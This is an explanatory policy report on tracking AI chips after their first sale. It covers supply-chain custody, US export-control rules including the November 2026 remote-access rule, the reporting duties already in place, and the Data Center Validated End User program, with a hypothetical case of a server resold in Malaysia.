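# Chain-of-custody reporting for AI chips after first sale

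## What happens to an AI chip after its first sale?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. Many accelerators grew out of graphics processors, so the industry still calls them GPUs. Chain-of-custody reporting means keeping a record of who holds each chip, where and since when, and telling an outside party, usually a government, when the holder changes. Some of this already happens when a chip is first sold out of the United States, because the exporter has to file the shipment's details with the US authorities. After that, the chip may be installed in a server, pass through two or three traders, run for some years in one data center and then in another, and end in a shredder, but no single record covers the whole path.

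The gap matters most to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, neither exporters nor Commerce officials had a reliable way to know who possessed AI chips after export. The US government has changed its rules since then, most recently on November 19, 2026. But as late as September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald pointed out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS's export records total past shipments and do not show which chips are in a given building today.

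### From the factory to the first data center

Several companies handle an accelerator before its first sale. According to Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026), Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them. Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC produce the silicon wafers; Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply memory; and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet do the assembly, testing and packaging. Custody changes often at this stage, but Nvidia is a party to most of the contracts and has a strong incentive to know where its goods are.

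AI chips seldom leave the factory bare. Nvidia usually delivers its data-center hardware as modules, subsystems or complete racks, and one of its Blackwell racks contains 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. An invoice may therefore list one rack where a regulator would want to count 72 chips, each with its own serial number.

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the year that ended on January 25, 2026, separates direct customers, which buy from Nvidia itself, from indirect customers, which buy through the direct ones. Direct customers include cloud companies, AI developers, distributors and server integrators, the companies that build accelerators into servers. One direct customer, which Nvidia does not name, accounted for 22% of the year's $215.9 billion in revenue and another for 14%, together roughly $78 billion.

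A buyer further down the supply chain from Nvidia may buy from a server integrator such as Dell, Super Micro, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, or from a reseller that a distributor supplies. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These distributors rarely sell to the final customer and instead work through many resellers around the world, most of them small. A university that orders one server may be the fourth owner of the chips inside it.

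The original seller knows less at each of these steps. Nvidia's invoice names the distributor, the distributor's invoice names the reseller, and only the reseller needs to have the university's name on file. A reseller also has a commercial reason to keep that name from its suppliers, who could otherwise approach the customer directly.

Nvidia received $42.3 billion in revenue in fiscal 2026 from customers headquartered in Taiwan, where many server builders are based, but it warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. It estimates that 76% of its data-center revenue from those customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. This figure, published for investors, is an estimate and doesn't locate the final buyers any more precisely, though Nvidia's sales staff may well have better information.

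A journalist at Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, thinks a manufacturer could track its immediate customers and perhaps the buyers after them, but that going further would cost too much. The article gives no cost estimate, though the structure of the reseller network makes the claim plausible. The law gives sellers only a limited incentive to track resales. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they have "knowledge" that it means to divert the chips to a place, user or use that the authorities have not approved. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds remaining gaps in enforcement among these intermediaries and calls for stronger checks on them.

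### Service, second owners and scrap

A chip is easiest to find in its first data center. Installation can take weeks or months after delivery, but the chip then stays in a rack, drawing power, for years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies of that size keep asset inventories for their own purposes. The rest is spread across many more owners. Epoch AI lists smaller AI-focused cloud companies ("neoclouds"), of which there are dozens, along with national computing projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories. A tracking scheme could cover most of the world's AI computing capacity by dealing with five companies, but most of its work would be in tracking the remaining 29%.

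When an AI chip's board fails, the operator may send it back to the integrator or to Nvidia and receive a different unit in exchange. When the operator upgrades, it may move the old servers to another site, sell them to a broker, or hand them to an IT asset disposition company, which removes, wipes, and resells or destroys retired equipment. A refurbisher tests the servers and resells them whole or in parts. Unsold equipment goes to a recycler for its metals.

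Old accelerators stay in demand for longer than one might expect. Nvidia, which has an interest in saying so, tells its shareholders that continual software improvements extend the useful life of its systems and keep earlier generations valuable. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes methods that let one training run combine different kinds of hardware, so someone could add old, unregistered chips to new, tracked ones and pass a regulatory threshold unnoticed. A record that began only with this year's production would omit those older chips.

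### Custody, ownership, location and use

Asking who has a chip can mean asking who physically possesses it (custody), who holds legal title to it (ownership), where it is (location), or who runs computations on it (use). A customer can use a chip over a network from another continent.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation into chips that one company owned and another used. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a US company that builds AI servers. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, bought 32 racks from Aivres for about $100 million, and by October 2025 the 2,304 GPUs in them were at its site in Jakarta. The user was INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal at the time. Indosat both owned the racks and had custody of them. If an investment fund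 had instead bought the racks and leased them to Indosat, and Indosat had installed them in a building it didn't own, the fund would have had ownership, Indosat custody, the landlord control of the location, and INF Tech the use.

State Street, the asset manager, describes Valor Compute Infrastructure as the first institutional fund dedicated to buying GPUs and leasing them out. crypto.news reports three leases under which a unit of SpaceX owes Valor close to $20 billion for Nvidia hardware. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic, the AI developer, access to about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs in its Colossus data centers. None of these accounts establishes that Anthropic uses the GPUs leased from Valor, but they show that the financier, operator and user of AI hardware are now quite often three separate companies.

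The four can also change independently. A fund can sell its title to servers without anyone touching them. An operator can move the servers to a new site without selling anything, and its customers may change by the hour. It therefore matters which events trigger a report, because a register that owners update only when they sell won't show a relocation.

### What a complete record would contain

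A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held an item, with dates and places, from manufacture to destruction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats a chain of custody for AI chips chiefly as a way to assign blame. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give every company in the chain a motive to watch its buyers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) focuses more on the data to be recorded. It would have makers register each high-performance chip at manufacture in a central registry that stores its ownership, transfers, place of use and declared purpose.

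A complete record would need at least the following for each chip:

- a unique identifier, and the identifiers of the board, server and rack that contain it;
- every holder, with the dates on which custody began and ended, and the owner wherever that is someone else;
- each location, including warehouses and repair shops;
- the reason for each change, such as sale, lease, relocation, repair or replacement;
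- some evidence for each entry, for instance a receiving report from the data center;
- a last entry for destruction, so that a scrapped chip does not stay on the books or come back under another name.

Who uses the chip is better treated as a separate record, since users change far too often for a custody log to follow.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such lifecycle tracking to nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping that states and inspectors use to keep track of uranium and plutonium. The comparison works well at the factory, since fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at the relevant level of miniaturization in 2023 and records would have to begin in only those few places. It works less well after chips leave the factory because, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges, manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year, the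 chips are easy to carry, and most of them do ordinary commercial work.

Auditors can reconstruct part of a chip's chain of custody from existing documents. Avellar and Grunewald propose that they take a random sample of exported chips and trace each through contracts, bills of lading (the carrier's description of a cargo and the parties to it), transport logs and the receiving facility's intake records. Certifiers of sustainable commodities use a similar method. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures, and they think tracing every chip this way is not feasible. They think the method would mostly confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. Such a check would not cover resellers, where chips are hardest to trace.

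### Why governments and researchers want the record, and why holders may resist

Export enforcement is the most immediate reason to keep records of AI chips after their first sale. According to Epoch AI, chips allegedly diverted or missing by the end of 2025 totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of H100s). That is about a quarter of what it estimates China had legally imported or made at home. Epoch AI treats the total as neither an upper nor a lower limit. Better records might also allow looser rules. CNAS argued in 2024 that export controls restricted harmless and dangerous buyers alike partly because officials could not tell who had the chips.

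Researchers and policymakers also want to know how much computing power each AI developer has, which they currently have to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A custody record could establish how many chips Google holds, but much of the uncertainty is about how Google divides them among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers.

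Chip records could also help verify international agreements on AI, though no current agreement needs such checks. If states agreed to limit large training runs, each would want to know where the others' chips were. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a registry of chip owners and locations among the tools for verification and estimates that one could be ready in under a year. That seems plausible for the database, but its entries could be false, and a government that started late would have to find the chips that had already gone missing.

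Holders have reasons to object to reporting. It takes staff time at every hand-over, and Tom's Hardware adds that close tracking might drive legitimate customers away. A full record would also reveal sensitive information, including who supplies whom and how much capacity a competitor has. Avellar and Grunewald note that the US government already keeps export filings from the public for commercial and national-security reasons. A registry would hold much more information than those filings.

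Sovereignty may be the hardest objection to meet. Tracking chips through a foreign company requires checking its records and perhaps visiting its premises, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this is practical without formal agreements between governments. Nvidia warns that burdensome license conditions on installing, maintaining and using its products push customers in China, the Middle East and elsewhere toward other suppliers. Nvidia has a financial interest in making this argument, but buyers who want independent control of their computers do have a reason to dislike reporting on them to Washington.

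Companies already keep records at every stage of a chip's life, though in separate files and for purposes of their own.

| Life stage | Usual record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and packaging | Production and test data, shipping records | Chip designer and its contractors |
| First sale | Purchase order and invoice; export filing if the goods leave the US | Designer and direct customer; US authorities |
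| Server or rack assembly | Build record listing the installed parts | Server integrator |
| Distribution and resale | Invoice for each deal; bill of lading or air waybill | Each trader, for its own deals; the carrier |
| Data-center service | Receiving report, rack inventory | Operator |
| Repair or replacement | Return and warranty record | Operator and manufacturer or integrator |
| Refurbishment and second sale | Invoice, test report, data-wiping report | Seller and refurbisher |
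| Recycling | Certificate of recycling or destruction, sometimes for a whole lot | Recycler and last owner |

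## Which resales and transfers does US law control?

US export law applies to the goods themselves. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, an H100 stays under US jurisdiction after it leaves the country. Any later owner may need a US license to sell it, even a foreign company that never dealt with Nvidia. Many resales need no license, however. Whether one is required depends on how fast the chip is, where it is going, who ultimately owns the buyer, and what the parties know about its intended use.

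The EAR cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If a company in Kuala Lumpur sells a running server to another Malaysian company, that is an in-country transfer even if the server stays in its rack. If the first company moves the server to its own site in Johor and keeps using it as before, there is no transfer. On a plain reading, there is also no transfer when an investment fund buys the server and leases it straight back to the same operator. A record of only the transactions that US law regulates would therefore miss some relocations and some changes of owner.

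Sales inside the United States normally need no export license. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarizes a CBS News investigation into US-based companies with Chinese owners that obtained advanced chips. Some of these companies later leased or sold the chips to companies in Southeast Asia. If the chips were in the United States at that point, sending them abroad was an export, and the Chinese-owned company, as the exporter, had to determine whether it needed a license.

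### Chips that never touch US soil

A server built in Taiwan can go from Taipei to Malaysia without passing through the United States, but the EAR still cover it through the foreign direct product rule. That rule puts a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly all advanced chip plants depend on American design software or tools. The version of the rule for advanced computing applies to every destination. BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rewrote the chip rules in November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The trip from Taipei to Malaysia therefore counts as a reexport.

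### Which chips are fast enough to count

BIS decides whether a chip is advanced mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP, a measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought into the regulations:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step is one multiplication and one addition. Data sheets usually count both operations already, so one can simply multiply the advertised speed by the number of bits in each operand. If a chip can work at several precisions, the highest result counts.

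An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. The formula uses the dense speed, at which the chip does all the arithmetic. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, for data in which the chip can skip half the values, but the formula does not use it.

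ECCN 3A090.a, the control category for the most capable chips, has a total processing performance (TPP) threshold of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold. Its inclusion matters for the second-hand trade because large operators are likely to be selling chips of that age. A slower chip can also qualify if its performance is high enough relative to its area, which discourages designers from dividing one large chip into several small ones. ECCN 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain controlled chips, so an H100 built into a server is still controlled.

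### Buyers with a parent in China

Since November 17, 2023, in addition to the rules based on a chip's destination, a seller has also needed a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. For this purpose, China includes Hong Kong. A seller therefore needs a license to sell to the German subsidiary of a Beijing company.

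For about a year, exporters were unsure whether this requirement still existed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved it to a different part of the regulations, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that BIS settled the question on May 31, 2026, with guidance that the older requirement had applied all along. The guidance also let genuine data-center operators keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of chips they already held, until further notice. CM Trade Law advises exporters to trace each customer's ownership to its ultimate owner.

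The test has limits because it depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singapore company whose Chinese founders live in Singapore may have no parent in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a license for many or all US-controlled goods. In 2025 it issued a rule to extend the list automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS then suspended that rule, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. A seller who finds a listed company among a buyer's shareholders has a reason to ask questions, but that shareholder's listing alone does not yet determine whether the sale needs a license.

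### The rule of November 19, 2026

Until that date, an ordinary Malaysian company with no parent in an embargoed country could generally buy an H100 server without a US license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication. The public may comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still amend the rule.

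The rule requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores older license requirements for Country Groups D:5, D:1 and D:4, the last two of which BIS uses for national-security and missile-technology concerns.

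Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Singapore without a license. The exemption depends on the buyer's headquarters, not the seller's, so if the cloud company later sells the same servers to a Thai business, the exemption does not cover the new buyer. For the same reason, the 32 racks that Indosat bought in Indonesia from the American company Aivres would now need a license.

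The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published days before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that treated countries differently by tier. It also controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training). BIS never enforced it, but the text stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the May 2025 announcement, so anyone who read the regulations then without the announcement would have misunderstood the law. Most of the text has now been removed, so descriptions of US chip controls that sort the world into tiers are out of date.

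The rule's 90-day deadline is for data centers that already provide large amounts of computing to customers headquartered in embargoed countries or Macau. Johnson instead reports that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain the new licenses, but the rule gives sellers only a 30-day allowance, which covers shipments already on their way and has conditions. Neither period is likely to cover a seller who signed a contract in October to deliver servers to Malaysia in January.

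The 90-day period is in another part of the rule, which requires a license for chips that serve such customers remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, describes this requirement as materially narrowing BIS's position since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not itself an export.

The new rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the term under Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "SI chip" in the rule is an AI chip, and the term does not refer to machines that surpass human beings. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the same term and credits the Treasury and the National Security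 Council with writing the rule.

### When a seller answers for a later buyer

A company that ships a chip without a required license can face a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake, but criminal charges require a willful violation. A seller's liability for a buyer's later misconduct depends mostly on the seller's "knowledge".

"Knowledge" has a broader meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is so or will happen, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of facts or willful avoidance of them. A seller who knows, in this sense, that a buyer is about to divert a chip may not complete the sale. The prohibition also covers financing, storing, transporting and servicing an item in connection with a known violation, so data-center operators wanted BIS's assurance that they could keep running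 their existing machines.

In practice, whether a sale can go ahead often depends on red flags, the circumstances that should make a seller suspicious. A seller who sees one must investigate it and, if the explanation is unconvincing, must refuse the sale or take the matter to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS has lengthened its list of red flags several times. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added eight, by the count in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance specifically on the diversion of AI chips. One of its warning signs was a data center that could not show it had the power, cooling or floor space to run the servers on order. The guidance also told sellers to check where a customer's parent company is headquartered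 and to take particular care with companies founded after the first chip controls of October 2022.

Suppose a server builder receives an order for 200 H100 servers from a Malaysian company. The company is four months old, pays through a third party, and will not name its data center. If the servers end up in China, the builder may be liable even if it had no proof they were going there. If the buyer is instead an established hosting company with a lease, a power contract and a believable list of customers, the builder has probably done enough. It is not liable merely because the hosting company resells the servers a year later.

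Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance on "self-blinding", steps to avoid bad information do not shield a seller from liability, and they count against it in an enforcement case. A March 2026 letter to the Commerce Department about Nvidia and Super Micro, published by the Senate Banking Committee, quotes this guidance. The senators argue that Nvidia cannot waive its diligence or outsource it, presumably to the server builders between it and the final customer.

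The standard matters most before the sale. It gives a seller good reason to question a new customer, but a seller who has had satisfactory answers has no general duty to check a year later whether the servers are still there. What the seller learns after the sale can still matter for the next order. If newspapers report that a customer's chips turned up in China, a new order from that customer may be a red flag, even if the same order would have looked routine before the reports.

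### Nvidia's diligence under question

In 2026 members of Congress and government officials asked whether Nvidia had met this standard. A June letter posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites recent indictments alongside public assurances from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. The letter also repeats an allegation by Culper Research that more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026 still came from China, partly through illegal diversion. This figure is weak evidence for the amount of smuggling because Culper is a short-seller, which profits if Nvidia's shares fall, and because the figure combines diverted chips with business through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, some of which may have been lawful.

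By October, US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). Much of the attention that autumn was on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that bought very large quantities of Nvidia chips. Commerce opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation of the company, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Justice Department had announced no charges by December 1.

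On December 2, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that if restricted chips had reached the wrong companies or countries, the government needed to know how. The Straits Times' *Nvidia has told US govt it will cooperate as Rubio demands accountability* (2026) reports both his statement and Nvidia's promise to cooperate fully with any investigation. Nvidia had set up a board committee in November to oversee national security and export controls, according to Prickett (2026) in *Nvidia clamps down on export rules*.

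Nvidia had also tightened its checks on buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, drawing on the Financial Times, describes a new list of verified companies that is less than half as long as the old one. Nvidia sent inspectors to customers' premises and telephoned their clients to check that the business was real. A cut this large suggests that the earlier vetting had let through many buyers that Nvidia would not now approve, though some may have dropped out for other reasons. The new checks should keep out shell companies, but they are less useful against a real company that passes inspection and later resells its chips.

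### One server, three transactions

In a hypothetical case, an American server builder sells a server with eight H100s to a Malaysian hosting company in December 2026. Six months later, the hosting company sells it to a second Malaysian company, which ships it abroad a year later. None of the companies has a parent in an embargoed country, and BIS has not changed the November rule in the meantime.

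The builder needs a license for the first sale because Malaysia is one of the five countries and the buyer is not American. BIS has a record of the sale in the license application, US customs has one in the export filing, and the builder has one in its customer file. If the server had come from a factory in Taiwan, the sale would still need a license, but there would be no US export filing and BIS would depend on the application.

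The second sale is an in-country transfer, and the hosting company now needs the license. Before November 19, the same resale would generally not have needed one. The server crosses no border, so no customs officer sees it. Unless the hosting company applies to BIS, only the two companies and whoever moves the server are certain to know about the sale. The builder may learn of it if the new owner asks for warranty service. The hosting company may not know that US law requires a license for a sale between two Malaysian businesses, but selling without one would still be unlawful.

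The shipment abroad is a reexport, for which the second company is responsible. Its need for a US license depends on the destination and the buyer:

| Destination and buyer | US license? |
|---|---|
| Japan, Japanese company | Generally no |
| Japan, subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, because of the parent's headquarters |
| Indonesia, Indonesian company | Yes, under the five-country requirement |
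| Indonesia, subsidiary of a US company | No, if the seller files the reports |
| China, any company | Yes |

Approval for China would be hard to get. Under a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS considers applications for certain chips case by case. One condition is that an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, which a used server already in Malaysia can hardly meet.

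Malaysia has its own rule for this last step. On July 14, 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone who exports US-origin high-performance AI chips, or moves them through Malaysia, needs a strategic trade permit. The ministry relied on a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires a trader who knows or reasonably suspects that an unlisted item will be misused to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The permit requirement gives Malaysian officials a legal reason to stop the server, and unlike American officials, they can search a container at Port Klang. But it applies only when chips leave or pass through the country, so it doesn't reveal the earlier sale between the two Malaysian companies.

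If the second company ships the server to China without telling anyone, it has broken US law and probably Malaysian law too. The hosting company broke US law if it made the local sale without a license. The builder, which had a license and no reason for suspicion, has most likely done nothing wrong. To establish any of this, an investigator would first have to learn that the server had left Malaysia and then find the second company. The only document linking that company to the server may be an invoice in the hosting company's files.

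## What must already be reported after a sale, and by whom?

Most of what the US government learns about an AI chip's whereabouts comes from the first exporter, around the time of the first shipment. Some later holders must apply for a license before reselling the chip, and some must keep records, but very few have to report anything once the chip is running in a data center.

### Export filings

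Before a controlled chip leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files Electronic Export Information through the Automated Export System, a database that US customs and the Census Bureau share. The filing identifies the exporter, the foreign recipient, any intermediary, the carrier and the destination. It also gives the goods' quantity, value and ECCN, and any license number. Goods that need a license need a filing whatever the shipment's value. BIS estimates in the Federal Register (2026) that a filing takes three minutes.

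One field in the export filing shows whether the foreign recipient is a direct consumer, a government body, a reseller or something else. An official could use it to search for every shipment of controlled chips that went to a reseller. But the filing lists goods by type and quantity, not by serial number, so the official would not know which individual chips to look for afterward. An exporter who learns that a filing was wrong must correct it, but nobody has to file again when the buyer resells the goods abroad.

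The exporter must also print a destination control statement on the invoice, which is a notice that the buyer may not resell or otherwise dispose of the goods without US approval unless US law already allows it. This notice is the only information that the law routinely requires a seller to pass down the chain, and it gives the government no information about the buyer.

### Records that companies keep until an official asks

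Part 762 of the EAR requires companies to keep their contracts, invoices, correspondence and shipping papers for five years and to produce them if BIS asks. It covers people under US jurisdiction who take part in an export or in a later reexport they know of, and anyone abroad whom another part of the EAR requires to keep records. An American server builder is plainly covered, but a Malaysian trader who buys a server locally and resells it without a license may never have heard of the duty, and BIS would have trouble enforcing it against them.

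The five-year record-keeping period runs from the export or from any later reexport or diversion that the company knows about, whichever comes last. A company that doesn't know what happened to its goods can therefore discard its records sooner. If an exporter shipped A100s in January 2022 and learned nothing more about them, it may discard its records in January 2027, just as chips of that age are reaching the second-hand market. The November 2026 rule amended part 762, so exporters should check the current text before discarding anything.

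BIS can also write reporting duties into an individual license. It might require the exporter to confirm delivery or to send in serial numbers after installation. The license holder must then pass the conditions on in writing to the companies they affect. The November rule requires licenses for most sales in five more countries, so such conditions may now be the quickest way for BIS to get information from later holders, and they would not require another rule. But BIS does not publish licenses, so outsiders cannot tell how often it includes reporting duties.

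### Special reports under part 743

Most of the standing reporting duties in the EAR are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*. As of December 2025, it contained duties for several kinds of goods and technology, only some of which relate to AI chips.

The oldest reporting requirement comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries to coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. Twice a year, exporters must report certain sensitive items they shipped to countries outside the group, but only if they shipped them under particular license exceptions or a validated end-user authorization. Each entry needs only the export control classification number (ECCN), the number of units and the destination country. Part 743 of the U.S. Export Administration Regulations explicitly exempts reexports. These reports probably don't cover AI chips at all, because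 the United States created the 3A090 category on its own rather than through Wassenaar.

A duty for high-performance computers comes much closer to a custody record. It applies to exports to a list of countries called Computer Tier 3. By the end of the month after the shipment, the exporter must send BIS:

- its own name and address, the license number and the date of export;
- the end user's name, address, telephone number and contact person;
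- the carrier and the number of the air waybill or bill of lading;
- the model numbers, serial numbers and performance of the machines.

For exports to China, the exporter also reports the number of a Chinese government end-user certificate. BIS could visit a data center and check such a report against the labels on the racks. The reporting duty also covers parts that upgrade a computer already abroad. But it falls only on the exporter, who files once, and it depends on a threshold for adjusted peak performance, which measures 64-bit arithmetic. AI work rarely needs 64-bit precision, and some recent accelerators are slow at it, so a very capable AI server could fall below the threshold. The server's serial number also doesn't necessarily identify the chips inside it.

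A similar rule covers thermal cameras. An exporter who sends more than 100 of certain models to certain countries without an individual license must report each camera's serial number, if it has one. Some exporters therefore already have to report serial numbers, but their reports describe the goods at export, and nobody has to update them.

Two reporting duties from 2024 do cover later events. One concerns the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the newest chips. Companies that share this technology under a general license, which spares them individual applications, must report exports, reexports and in-country transfers every year. They must also tell BIS within 30 days when certain foreign employees leave and, if known, whether those employees are going to a country of concern. The other duty applies much the same approach to quantum technology. A data center operator,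 however, can move a thousand H100s to another city in the same country without telling BIS.

### Quarterly reports from chip factories

Chip factories, which the rules call front-end fabricators, have had their own reporting duty since 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a few months after researchers found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. The worry was that a front company could order chips on another's behalf. BIS therefore presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip unless the factory can show otherwise, for example by dealing with a designer that BIS trusts.

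A factory that makes 3A090.a chips for an "authorized" designer must file a report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The report must give the designer's name, address and contact person, the product names and the quantity sold, and have a know-your-customer form attached. A factory may leave out authorized designers that are also on BIS's list of approved designers, which included Nvidia and AMD from the start. Most of the world's AI chips can therefore leave the factory without appearing in a quarterly report.

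That makes sense for catching front companies, since Nvidia isn't suspected of being one, but it is much less useful for tracking chips. The reports count units by model and don't follow them past the designer, which hasn't yet sold them. A registry with a "birth certificate" for every chip would need to get it from the companies this duty leaves out. The November rule has since given factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that face a license requirement. It also amended part 743, so some details of the reports may have changed.

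### Reports on American buyers abroad

The November rule adds a reporting requirement tied to its exclusion for American companies in the five newly restricted countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor is responsible for the reporting.

This duty can apply to a second owner because it covers the transferor. If an American cloud company in Singapore sells 500 servers to another American company there, the sale is an in-country transfer, and the seller must report it or lose the exclusion. The summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the contents of the reports only as "certain reporting requirements". It matters a great deal whether the reports include serial numbers and street addresses or only totals.

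The reports will cover some very large fleets, since American cloud companies have built heavily in Southeast Asia, but those companies are among the least likely to sell chips secretly. Reports from a small, recently formed American company that orders a few hundred servers for a site in Johor would be more valuable, because it can use the same exclusion, which leaves BIS with no license application to examine.

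The November rule can also require a chip holder to apply for a license when it has sold nothing. If a foreign data center begins to provide a large amount of computing to companies from China or another embargoed country, its owner or operator may need a license, even if it had no part in the original export. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. The application would give BIS current information about chips that might have changed hands twice since they left the factory. But the requirement depends on who uses the chips, so a data center with no such customers never has to apply.

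### The Data Center Validated End User program

The Data Center Validated End User authorization, which BIS created in October 2024, imposes the most extensive continuing duties, but its present status is uncertain. It extended an older arrangement under which BIS vets a foreign company once and then lets exporters ship to it without a separate license each time. According to *Export license exception expanded*, a data center operator must meet strict requirements up front, and American suppliers can then ship to it under a general authorization.

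In outline, the program works like this:

1. The operator applies to BIS. It names its owners, its sites and the chips it wants, describes its current and prospective customers, and explains its physical and network security.
2. The government of the host country assures the United States that the technology will be safe and secure, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) explains.
3. A committee of US agencies reviews the application. The operator must agree to let US officials inspect the site.
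4. If the committee approves, BIS authorizes particular items for particular locations. Before shipping, an exporter gets a certification from the operator that it understands the conditions.
5. The operator keeps a log of the chips it holds and reports to BIS twice a year. US officials may visit to compare the log with the racks.
6. The operator may move chips within the country only between its own approved sites.

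The sixth condition covers relocation, which the ordinary rules on transfers do not. If BIS has the list of approved sites and each site's inventory, it can notice when 200 chips disappear from one log and don't appear in another. An unapproved second owner cannot legally acquire the chips without a separate authorization. This is close to a working custody system for one operator, though between visits the log's accuracy depends on the operator's honesty.

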